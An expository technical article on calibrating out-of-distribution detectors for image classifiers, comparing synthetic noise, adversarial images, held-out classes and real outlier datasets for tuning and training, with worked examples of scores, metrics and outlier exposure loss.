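# Calibrating out-of-distribution detectors: real hard outliers versus synthetic noise

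## What an out-of-distribution detector is and where outlier data enters it

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. Classifiers need one because they assign every input to a known class. An image classifier with ten classes, for example, assigns one of the ten even to a picture that fits none of them, often with a high probability. A detector added to the classifier can withhold that prediction or pass the picture to a person.

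A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, assigns each image to one of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. Given a photograph of a bicycle, it may label it an automobile, but any label it returns will be wrong. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector should flag the bicycle and let through new photographs of cats and trucks. Photographs from the same distribution as the training set are called in-distribution (ID) data, or normal data. The bicycle is an outlier, or OOD example.

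Older fields study closely related problems. Open-set recognition has almost the same task. Anomaly detection treats all normal data as a single class. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) adds that the training data for anomaly detection may already contain some anomalies.

Because nobody can list everything that falls outside a classifier's ten classes, detector builders use example outliers. These may be random noise, artificial examples made to lie just outside the normal data, classes left out of training, or a real dataset of something else. How a detector handles an input such as a bicycle can depend on which type its builders chose and at what stage they used it.

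### Three scores and a threshold

A detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each input $x$ and flags the input as a likely outlier if $S(x) \ge \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the threshold. Some papers use the opposite sign for the score, which changes only the direction of the inequality.

The simplest common score needs nothing beyond the classifier's output. For each class $i$ the network computes a number $f_i(x)$, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The score is the largest probability with a minus sign:

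$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed this maximum softmax probability (MSP) score as a baseline after finding that outliers tend to receive a lower top probability than correctly classified normal inputs. The probability is a poor guide on its own, since their classifier of handwritten digits gave random Gaussian noise an average top probability of 91%. But a detector only needs to rank inputs, and genuine digits usually received a higher probability than that.

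Softmax discards the overall size of the logits. With three classes, the logits (10, 2, 1) and (5, −3, −4) give the same top probability, 99.95%, although the first set is much larger. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information, the energy:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

Here $T$ is a temperature, usually 1. The two sets of logits have energies of −10.0 and −5.0, and the second is more suspect because its energy is higher. Ordinary classifier training tends to lower the energy of the training data, so outliers should have higher energy. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

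The Mahalanobis score uses the network's internal features. Let $h(x)$ be the activations in the layer before the output. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean $\mu_c$ of these features for each class $c$ over the training images, together with one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes. The score is the distance to the nearest class mean:

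$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The covariance matrix weights deviations so that they count for more in directions where normal images vary less. All three scores are post-hoc, meaning they work on a trained classifier without retraining it.

### Measuring a detector

The main metric is usually AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random normal input, so a perfect detector reaches 100% and guessing gives 50%. AUROC requires no threshold, unlike FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. FPR95 is the error rate on one class at the threshold where the detector classifies 95% of the other class correctly.

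Suppose twenty normal photographs receive the scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. Of twenty bicycles, eighteen score above 20, and the other two score 5.5 and 3.5. There are 400 ways to pair a bicycle with a normal photograph. The eighteen high-scoring bicycles score higher than the normal photograph in all 360 of their pairs, and the other two do so in five and three of theirs. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the bicycle scores higher, which is 368/400, or 92%.

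The FPR95 depends on which class the 95% refers to. If it refers to the normal photographs, a threshold of 20 accepts nineteen of the twenty and misses two of the twenty bicycles, so the FPR95 is 10%. If it refers to the bicycles, the threshold has to drop to 5.5 to catch nineteen of them, and the detector then also flags fifteen normal photographs, so the FPR95 is 75%.

Both conventions are widely used. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fix the share of outliers caught and count false alarms. Liu and colleagues fix the share of normal inputs accepted and count missed outliers. For CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with outlier exposure (a method that teaches a model to be uncertain on a set of outliers), the two papers report average FPR95s of 9.5% and 8.5%, respectively. These figures are close but not directly comparable, because the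 first is a rate of false alarms, the second is a rate of misses, and the papers use different test outliers.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that such figures are different metrics with the same name, and that some papers never state which one they use. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) adds that papers cite others that made the opposite choice without explaining the switch. AUROC does not have this problem, because exchanging the two classes and reversing the score leaves it unchanged.

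### Kinds of outlier and the datasets that supply them

Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways. Semantic shift introduces new classes, such as the bicycle, and covariate shift changes how known classes look, as when a truck is photographed at night. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write the data as a joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. Covariate shift changes $P(X)$ but not the set of labels, while semantic shift changes both $P(Y)$ and $P(X)$. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes, so a bicycle photographed at night is shifted on both.

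Most work on OOD detection aims to detect semantic shift, where inputs belong to classes that were absent from the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts a blurred dog as in-distribution, since a classifier trained on dogs should still recognise it.

A handful of image datasets recur in the published tests:

- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes. They have no class in common, but both come from the same larger collection, so their pictures look alike.
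- ImageNet in its usual form has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Larger editions run to some 22,000 classes, and researchers draw on the extra ones for outliers.
- Tiny ImageNet is a 200-class subset of ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. Some of its pictures overlap with CIFAR, and Zhang and colleagues remove 1,203 of them before using the rest as outliers.
- SVHN consists of colour photographs of house numbers, also at 32 by 32 pixels. Its ten classes are the digits 0 to 9.
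- Textures consists of images of surface patterns. It serves as an outlier set for CIFAR and ImageNet classifiers alike.

OpenOOD is a benchmark that specifies which outlier datasets to test a detector on for each normal dataset. Its first version appeared in 2022, and papers such as *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still use the dataset groupings from version 1.5.

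Those groupings separate near outliers, which resemble the normal data in content or statistics, from far outliers, which are clearly unlike it. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near group is CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far group is SVHN, Textures, MNIST's handwritten digits and Places365's scenes. The original *OpenOOD* (2022) describes near sets as having only semantic shift and far sets as also having obvious covariate shift.

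This works less well for ImageNet, whose thousand classes are so varied that similarity is hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues therefore sort ImageNet's outlier sets by how badly detectors do on them, so "near" there means difficult. According to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), papers vary considerably in how they use the terms, although "near" usually refers to the difficult cases.

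People find near outliers fairly easy. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), human participants who picked out the CIFAR-10 classes from a mixture with CIFAR-100 reached an AUROC of 95.9%. The three scores do worse on the near group, as the AUROC figures (in per cent) from Zhang and colleagues show:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
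|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 80.9 | 79.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 58.7 | 69.4 |

With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, MSP and energy distinguish the near group from normal data slightly better than they distinguish the far group. A person's judgment of how closely an outlier resembles the normal data therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a given detector will miss it. A hard outlier is one that the detector tends to accept as normal, such as either of the two low-scoring bicycles in the numerical example.

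Many papers call hard outliers "hard negatives" because, by convention, normal inputs are the positive class and outliers the negative class. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) brought hard negative mining to OOD detection. Its method scores a pool of outliers with the current detector and favours those with low outlier scores for the next round of training. Hardness in this sense depends on both the outlier and the detector, so it changes as the detector changes.

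Some outliers are hard to detect because of how the scores work. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 53.7%, little better than guessing. Training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so the classifier placed dogs near cats in feature space. Li and colleagues argue that every score in this family measures either uncertainty about the label or distance in feature space, and that neither is the same as coming from another distribution. They doubt that training on outliers fixes this mismatch, but outliers do at least add information that the normal classes lack.

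### Where outlier data enters

Calibrating a detector means using data to train it or to set its threshold or parameters. The older and more common sense of the word in machine learning concerns stated probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) calls a classifier calibrated if about 80 out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are correct.

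The two senses can conflict even when the same quantity is being adjusted. Guo and colleagues divide the logits by a temperature so that the probabilities match the model's accuracy. ODIN, a detector that Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) built on the MSP score in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, also divides by a temperature, which can be as high as 1,000. At that temperature, with ten classes and logits of ordinary size, every top probability is just above 10%. These probabilities are useless as measures of confidence, but they separate outliers from normal images better than the original ones did.

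Outlier data can be used to choose a detector's threshold, to set the parameters of its score or in its training loss. Choosing the threshold changes the detector least, and it doesn't require outliers. Liu and colleagues set it so that the detector accepts a high fraction of normal data. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared thresholds chosen with and without outliers, using ODIN on a CIFAR-10 classifier. A threshold that accepted 95% of normal images missed 4.3% of Tiny ImageNet and 50.9% of SVHN. When they used CIFAR-100 as example outliers to choose the threshold, the misses fell to 0.5% and 17.0%, but false alarms on normal images rose from 5% to 19.6%. Changing the threshold trades missed outliers against false alarms, but it doesn't change the ordering of the scores, so the AUROC stays the same.

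A detector's parameters change how it ranks images. ODIN has two, its temperature and the size of a small change it makes to each image's pixels to raise the top probability. The change tends to affect normal images more than outliers. Liang and colleagues tried ten temperatures and 21 sizes on 1,000 images held out from each outlier dataset, and kept the pair with the lowest FPR95. Lee and colleagues compute a Mahalanobis score at every layer of the network and sum the scores, using weights they fit by logistic regression on validation samples.

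The deepest point of entry is the training loss, the quantity that the network minimises as it learns:

$$L = L_{\text{task}}(\text{normal data}) + \beta \, L_{\text{out}}(\text{outliers})$$

The first term rewards correct labels, the second penalises the network for treating outliers as normal, and $\beta$ sets the balance. In Liu and colleagues' version, the second term penalises the network when an outlier's energy is too low or a normal image's energy is too high. Outliers used in training change the network itself, so they can also affect its accuracy on the original ten classes.

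A sound test therefore keeps up to three sets of outliers apart: training outliers for the loss, tuning outliers for the threshold and parameters, and test outliers for measuring the result. For CIFAR classifiers, Zhang and colleagues take training outliers from 597 ImageNet classes and tuning outliers from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes, and neither set shares a class with the test outliers. In the first version of OpenOOD, training and test outliers shared classes, which they say turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. The newer version separates the sets only by class. Tiny ImageNet supplies both tuning and test outliers, so the test classes are new to a detector tuned this way, but some of them come from the same source as the tuning outliers.

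## Setting the threshold and parameters: noise, held-out classes or real outliers

### A threshold from normal data alone

Builders can set a threshold without outliers, using only normal images held out from training. They can choose the value at which a fixed share of those images, such as 95%, passes.

Conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that turns scores into error guarantees, makes this exact for a finite sample. Let $S_1, \dots, S_n$ be the outlier scores of $n$ normal calibration images, and let $\alpha$ be the false-alarm rate the builders will accept. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these scores, where

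$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. If the detector flags only images that score above the threshold, it flags a new normal image with probability at most $\alpha$.

The guarantee requires the calibration images and the new normal image to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. The detector raises a false alarm only if the new score takes one of the top $n+1-k$ places, which happens with probability $(n+1-k)/(n+1)$.

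The twenty normal photographs from the earlier example have scores from 1 to 20. For a target of 10%, $k = \lceil 21 \times 0.9 \rceil = 19$, so the threshold is 19 and the false-alarm probability is 2/21, or 9.5%. For a target of 5%, the threshold is 20 and the probability is 1/21, or 4.8%. A target of 1% requires at least 99 calibration images, because with twenty, $k$ would be 21 and there is no 21st score.

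These probabilities are averages over all the calibration sets the builders might have drawn, and a small set can produce a false-alarm rate well above the average. With twenty images and the threshold at their highest score, there is a 12% chance that the detector's true false-alarm rate is above 10%. With 1,000 images and a target of 5%, the true rate usually lies between about 3.6% and 6.4%.

Calibrating on training images breaks exchangeability. The network has already fitted these images, so their outlier scores tend to be too low, and new normal images set off more false alarms than the target allows. Exchangeability also fails if the normal data change after calibration, such as when a camera calibrated by day is used at night.

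Builders can't tell from the rule how many outliers the detector will miss. In the example, the detector misses two of the twenty bicycles at a threshold of 20. If all twenty had scored below 20, the threshold would be the same and the detector would miss them all. The miss rate also varies between real datasets, as in the ODIN figures for Tiny ImageNet and SVHN. Builders could use the same quantile rule to limit misses if they had a sample of outliers exchangeable with future ones, but they rarely know what those will be.

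### What the parameters do

ODIN's two parameters are the temperature $T$ and the size $\epsilon$ of the change to each pixel. Writing $p_i(x;T)$ for the softmax probability of class $i$ after dividing the logits by $T$, its score is

$$S_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = -\max_i p_i(\tilde{x};T), \qquad \tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log \max_i p_i(x;T)\big)$$

ODIN uses the gradient to move every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability.

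The temperature determines which differences between logits affect the score. At a temperature of 1, an image with logits (8, 0, 0) has a top probability of 99.93% and one with logits (8, 1, −10) has 99.91%. The second image is slightly more suspect because its second-highest logit is closer to the top one. At a temperature of 1,000, the probabilities are 33.5% and 33.6%, and the order reverses. The score now depends on the gap between the top logit and the average of all of them, which is wider for the second image. Which ranking works better depends on the logits that outliers produce.

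In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) proposed a detector that clips the network's internal activations before computing a score. It replaces each activation $z$ in the layer before the output with $\min(z, c)$, where $c$ is the clipping level. Sun and colleagues had noticed that outliers produced very high activations in a few units of an ImageNet network, which raised the logits and made the network overconfident. They set $c$ at a percentile of the activations on normal data. Clipping at the 90th percentile leaves nine in ten normal activations unchanged. With the energy score on a ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer image network), clipping raised the average AUROC over four outlier sets from 86.2% to 93.0%.

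Xu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *VRA*, asked whether clipping is the best such change. They looked for the function $g$ that widens the gap between normal and outlier activations most while altering normal activations least, which means minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[(g(z)-z)^2\big] - 2\kappa\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[g(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[g(z)]\big)$$

where $\kappa$ sets the balance between the two aims. Setting the derivative to zero at each value of $z$ gives

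$$g^*(z) = z + \kappa\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{out}}(z)}{p_{\text{in}}(z)}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the densities of activations for normal images and outliers. The best function lowers an activation by $\kappa$ if it is twice as common among outliers as among normal images, and raises it by $\kappa/2$ if it is half as common. The function therefore depends on the outlier density, which the builders don't know.

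Xu and colleagues plotted $g^*$ for several real outlier sets and found that it lowers both very low and very high activations and raises those in between. Their detector imitates this with three parameters, a low cut $a$, a high cut $b$ and a boost $\gamma$:

$$g(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & z < a \\ z + \gamma & a \le z \le b \\ b & z > b \end{cases}$$

The VRA paper also measured how much better the ideal function could do. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, a simpler VRA without the boost had an average AUROC of 90.2%. Estimating both densities from all the normal and outlier data raised it to 99.7%, and estimating them from a random 1% gave 94.2%. Both estimates used the test outliers, so these scores are ceilings that a builder could not expect to reach.

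PLF, a piecewise-linear detector, is more flexible still. It joins three straight segments, one of which may slope downwards, and has seven parameters: two breakpoints, two slopes and three heights. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived it from an objective that separates the two distributions of activations and discards information irrelevant to detection. In their analysis, too, the best shape depends on the outliers. Clipping high activations suits noisier outliers, and removing low ones suits outliers whose activations have heavier tails.

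### Noise and adversarial images as tuning outliers

Gaussian noise images are the easiest tuning outliers to generate. Sun and colleagues drew each pixel from a standard normal distribution, then tried seven percentiles for ReAct's clipping level. The 90th percentile gave the lowest FPR95 on noise. It was also the best of the seven on the real test outliers, with an average AUROC of 93.0%, compared with 92.4% for the 95th percentile and 92.1% for the 85th.

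Sun and colleagues found that noise, like real outliers, produces overly high activations, even though it looks nothing like a photograph. A clipping detector relies on this property, so noise can be a fair guide to where to set the clipping threshold. They traced the high activations to batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations using averages from the training data. When they used averages from the outliers instead, the AUROC on iNaturalist, a set of plant photographs, rose from 90.0% to 99.6% without clipping. Xu and colleagues doubt that batch normalisation is the whole cause, because on an older network, VGG-16, ReAct did worse than the plain energy score both with and without it.

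Adversarial images start from normal ones. The fast gradient sign method shifts every pixel by a small amount in the direction that increases the network's loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the correct label $y$:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x,y)\big)$$

The altered image can look unchanged to a person, although the network may now misclassify it. ODIN takes a similar step for the opposite purpose, changing the pixels to make the network more confident. Lee and colleagues had already suggested in 2018 using such adversarial images to tune the Mahalanobis score.

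Both methods require setting a strength, which is the spread of the noise in one and the size of the pixel shift in the other. Developers have usually picked it by hand. Calibrating without real outliers therefore means choosing a strength instead of a dataset.

### Holding out classes

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, take tuning outliers from the training set itself. A network that never saw trucks can treat trucks as outliers, and photographs of trucks from the same collection should be hard ones. The procedure has seven steps:

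1. Draw $M$ training classes at random and set them aside as tuning outliers.
2. Train a copy of the network on the remaining classes.
3. Draw several tuning sets, each with equal numbers of normal images and held-out ones.
4. Repeat with new random classes until there are $N$ copies.
5. Search for the detector parameters with the highest AUROC, averaged over all copies and tuning sets.
6. Do the same for other values of $M$, and keep the value with the highest AUROC on freshly drawn tuning sets.
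7. Apply the chosen parameters to the original network, which trained on every class.

If $\phi$ stands for the detector's parameters, $f_i$ for the $i$-th copy and $D_{ij}$ for the $j$-th of its $J$ tuning sets, step 5 computes

$$\phi^*_M = \arg\max_\phi \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \text{AUROC}(\phi; f_i, D_{ij})$$

Averaging over copies keeps one unusual draw of classes from determining the result. The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which selects each new setting based on those already tried.

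Training the copies takes the most compute. For CIFAR-10, Mondal and colleagues held out one to five classes, with ten random draws for each number of classes, so they had to train 50 networks. CIFAR-100 took 80 networks, with 5 to 40 classes held out. For ImageNet-1K, the usual 1,000-class version, they held out 50 to 300 classes with five draws for each number, or 30 networks per architecture. They also tested ImageNet-200, a 200-class version. They warn that the compute required could become a problem for large language models, or for tasks such as labelling every pixel of an image.

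They compared held-out classes with the two synthetic alternatives. The noise had a mean pixel value of 128 and a standard deviation of 32, 64 or 128, and the adversarial shifts had a size of 0.005, 0.01 or 0.1. They chose the strength, like $M$, by the AUROC on fresh examples of the same kind.

The experiment covered ReAct, VRA, PLF and two other detectors, each with one parameter. ASH sets the largest activations to a common value and the rest to zero. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance in feature space to the $k$-th nearest training image. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over the six test sets for CIFAR-100 (with a ResNet-18) and the five for ImageNet-1K (with a ResNet-50).

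| Detector (parameters) | CIFAR-100: noise | Adversarial | Held-out | ImageNet-1K: noise | Adversarial | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (1) | 76.8 | 79.2 | 80.7 | 87.2 | 85.0 | 86.6 |
| ASH (1) | 79.1 | 79.2 | 79.0 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| Nearest neighbour (1) | 81.5 | 81.5 | 81.6 | 71.4 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| VRA (3) | 68.7 | 79.1 | 80.8 | 82.3 | 83.2 | 85.2 |
| PLF (7) | 67.6 | 80.1 | 80.9 | 84.5 | 84.2 | 86.4 |

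On CIFAR-100, VRA and PLF score twelve to thirteen points lower when tuned on noise than when tuned on held-out classes. Against CIFAR-10 outliers, PLF reaches an AUROC of 65.4% with noise tuning and 78.7% with held-out classes. Against MNIST's handwritten digits, the noise-tuned version scores 51.8%, close to chance. Tuning on adversarial images avoids most of this loss and on average comes within two points of tuning on held-out classes.

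The ReAct results on ImageNet-1K fit Sun and colleagues' account. With a ResNet-50, noise tuning was the best of the three tuning methods on four of the five test sets and trailed by 0.03 points on the fifth. But with MobileNet-V2, a smaller network for phones, it came last on all five. The choice of tuning outliers barely affected the nearest-neighbour score on either CIFAR dataset.

On ImageNet-1K, held-out classes beat noise by a smaller average margin, about two points for PLF and three for VRA. With the ResNet-50, PLF did best with held-out classes on three of the five test sets (according to the paper's table; its text gives five), and noise was better on the other two, by 5.1 points on Textures. With MobileNet-V2, PLF did best with held-out classes on four sets, and VRA averaged 81.0% when tuned on noise and 81.1% when tuned on held-out classes.

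Step 6 compares AUROCs measured on different sets of held-out classes, so it may favour the value of $M$ that gives the easiest task over the one that best predicts performance on real outliers. On ImageNet-200, the values it selected for ASH, the nearest-neighbour score and PLF had the lowest average test AUROC of all the values tried. The loss was only about 0.9 points in each case, because the number of held-out classes made little difference there.

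### What real tuning outliers add

Mondal and colleagues also compared their results with those of the same detectors tuned on real outliers, as in the OpenOOD benchmark. The outliers came from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR networks and from OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs, for the ImageNet networks.

Tuning on real outliers instead of held-out classes helped mainly with detecting far outliers. It gave a higher AUROC on far outliers for all five detectors on both ImageNet datasets. On ImageNet-1K, it raised this AUROC from 91.9% to 95.3% for PLF and from 91.9% to 94.9% for VRA, while the one-parameter detectors gained a percentage point or less.

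The real dataset added little on near outliers. Held-out classes gave the higher near AUROC in eight of the ten ImageNet comparisons, mostly by less than a percentage point. This is consistent with the method, because classes from one photographic collection resemble each other, so the search includes few far outliers. VRA on ImageNet-1K was an exception, with 77.8% for real outliers and 75.3% for held-out classes.

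The CIFAR results are less consistent. On CIFAR-10, real outliers raised PLF's near-OOD AUROC from 86.8% to 89.7% but lowered ASH's from 78.0% to 75.3%. On CIFAR-100, nearly all the differences were below one percentage point.

Some of the gains may arise because the tuning and test outliers come from the same source. OpenImage-O supplies both tuning outliers and one of the three far test sets for ImageNet, and Tiny ImageNet does much the same for CIFAR's near test sets. The 3.4-point gain for PLF on ImageNet-1K is therefore probably larger than the gain from tuning on a real dataset would be for outliers from other sources.

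### Tuning on one real dataset and testing on another

Tuning on real outliers can also lead to poor parameter choices. In *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019) tuned ODIN and the Mahalanobis score on one outlier dataset at a time and tested them on the others, a design they took from earlier work. For CIFAR-100 they used thirteen outlier datasets, including photographs of scenes and food, house numbers, clothing, letters and pure noise.

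House numbers from SVHN show the size of the effect. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis score detected them with an AUROC of 96.5% after tuning on SVHN itself. After tuning on each of the other twelve sets, its average was 68.9%, with a standard deviation of 29.7 points. ODIN fell from 91.6% to 80.2%. (The caption of the supplementary table with these averages describes its rows as tuning sets. The figures for the untuned detectors match the paper's results for each test set, so the rows must be test sets.)

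The best tuning set depended on which outliers the detector had to detect. For detecting resized Tiny ImageNet pictures with the Mahalanobis score, the best tuning sets included two collections of scenes and Gaussian noise, so a real dataset was not always a better choice than noise. For detecting pictures of clothing, the best were handwritten digits and printed letters.

Small artefacts in the tuning data also affected the results. Techapanurak and colleagues found that the widely used cropped versions of two outlier datasets had a black frame two pixels wide, which they removed for their main results. When they left the frame on those two of the twelve tuning sets, the Mahalanobis score's average on SVHN was 62.0% instead of 68.9%.

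Their own answer was a detector with nothing to tune. It replaces the network's last layer with one that measures the cosine of the angle between an image's features $h(x)$ and a weight vector $w_i$ for each class:

$$\cos\theta_i = \frac{w_i^\top h(x)}{\|w_i\| \, \|h(x)\|}$$

During training, the network multiplies the cosines by a scale that it predicts for each image, then applies softmax. The largest cosine is the score, and a low value marks an outlier. On SVHN, this method reached 96.9%, slightly more than the Mahalanobis score achieved when tuned on SVHN itself.

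The method requires retraining, which lowered the DenseNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.0% to 75.7%. Outlier data may also have influenced the design, because Techapanurak and colleagues compared variants of the layer on resized Tiny ImageNet, one of their test sets. When they fixed the scale by hand, the AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the normal data ranged from 62.0% to 96.5%, depending on the value.

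### How the number of parameters governs the harm

If each parameter can take ten values, ReAct has ten possible settings, VRA has a thousand and PLF has ten million. Noise is easy to tell from photographs, so a large share of these settings may separate the two almost perfectly, leaving their AUROCs on noise too similar to choose between them. Some of these settings will still fail on real outliers, and a detector with more parameters has more of them, which would explain the heavy losses of VRA and PLF on CIFAR-100. Mondal and colleagues also suspect that the more flexible detectors overfit to the synthetic outliers.

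The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how much noise tuning harms a detector. On CIFAR-10, tuning on noise instead of held-out classes made VRA 15.4 points worse but PLF only 3.3 points worse, although PLF has more than twice as many parameters. Even a detector with one parameter can do much worse after noise tuning. On ImageNet-1K with the ResNet-50, the nearest-neighbour score detected iNaturalist with an AUROC of 63.8% after noise tuning and 86.0% after held-out tuning. Its only parameter is the number of neighbours, which could be anything from 1 to 500. Noise probably lies so far from every training image that the score detects it with any of these values, which would leave the choice to chance.

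The range searched for each parameter matters too. Xu and colleagues also tuned VRA on noise, but they report an average AUROC of 96.9% for CIFAR-10, compared with 74.5% for Mondal and colleagues' noise-tuned version. The two studies used different networks and some different test sets, but their searches also differed. Xu and colleagues tried only 120 combinations, with the low cut between the 50th and 70th percentiles of normal activations and the boost no higher than 0.7. Mondal and colleagues let the low cut range from the 10th to the 80th percentile and the boost go up to 5. The narrower ranges left less room for a bad setting. However, those ranges followed from a design based on plots of real outliers, so Xu and colleagues' noise-tuned detector still depended indirectly on real outlier data.

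Many parameters do no harm of this kind if outliers have no part in setting them. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divide the range of activations into 100 intervals and give each its own multiplier $\theta_k$. If $I_k$ is the contribution of the activations in interval $k$ to the network's largest logit, the multipliers that best separate normal data from outliers, for a fixed overall size, are

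$$\theta_k \propto \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[I_k] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[I_k]$$

Zhao and colleagues then drop the outlier term. They argue that hard outliers have nearly the same pattern of contributions as normal images, so subtracting it hardly changes the direction of $\theta$, while easy outliers have contributions too small to change it much. The remaining term is an average over normal training images, with nothing to search for. They report that this version performs almost as well as one fitted with real outliers.

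## Training against a real and varied outlier dataset

A tuned detector can only use the features its network already has. If training never required the network to tell dogs from cats, no threshold or clipping level will separate them. Outlier exposure (OE) adds outliers to training so that the network learns features that distinguish them from in-distribution data. Hendrycks and colleagues named the method in 2018. Salehi and colleagues note that concurrent work explored a similar idea for small image classifiers.

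### The loss and its uniform target

For a classifier with $K$ classes, where $p_i(x)$ is the softmax probability of class $i$, OE minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p_i(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on a normal image $x$ with correct label $y$. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's prediction for an outlier $x'$, which needs no label. This term reaches its minimum, $\log K$, when the network assigns probability $1/K$ to every class.

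Suppose a classifier knows airplanes, cats and trucks. It gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.90 for "cat", so the first term is $-\ln 0.90 = 0.105$. The training outlier is a photograph of a teapot, with probabilities of 0.90 for airplane, 0.08 for cat and 0.02 for truck. Its loss is

$$\frac{0.105 + 2.526 + 3.912}{3} = 2.181$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the total is $0.105 + 0.5 \times 2.181 = 1.196$. If further training moves the teapot's probabilities to 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, its loss falls to 1.111, close to the minimum of $\ln 3 = 1.099$. The total then falls to 0.661. The teapot's top probability is now 0.40, so by MSP score it looks far more suspect than the cat.

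The gradient of the outlier loss with respect to the logit of class $i$ is $p_i - 1/K$. For the teapot's first prediction, this is 0.57 for airplane, −0.25 for cat and −0.31 for truck, so a training step lowers the airplane logit and raises the other two. The gradient shrinks to zero as the prediction becomes uniform, so an outlier whose prediction is already nearly uniform barely changes the network.

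Hendrycks and colleagues set the weight $\beta$ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, which barely affected classification accuracy. They chose these values using synthetic outliers, such as uniform noise, averages of two normal images and normal images with shuffled patches. Synthetic outliers were therefore good enough to set $\beta$, although the training itself used real ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried adding an extra class for outliers, but it detected them less well than the uniform target did. Because the loss acts on all the class probabilities and the MSP score uses only the highest, they then tried scoring each input by $\frac{1}{K}\sum_i \log p_i(x)$, which is highest for a uniform prediction. With Tiny ImageNet as the normal data, this raised the average AUROC from 92.2% to 95.5%.

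### Losses on energy and features

The uniform target leaves the overall size of the logits free. Logits of (10, 10, 10) give a perfectly uniform prediction, yet their energy is −11.1, which the energy score would treat as normal. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned with a loss on the energy itself:

$$L_{\text{out}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\max(0,\, S_{\text{energy}}(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - S_{\text{energy}}(x'))^2\big]$$

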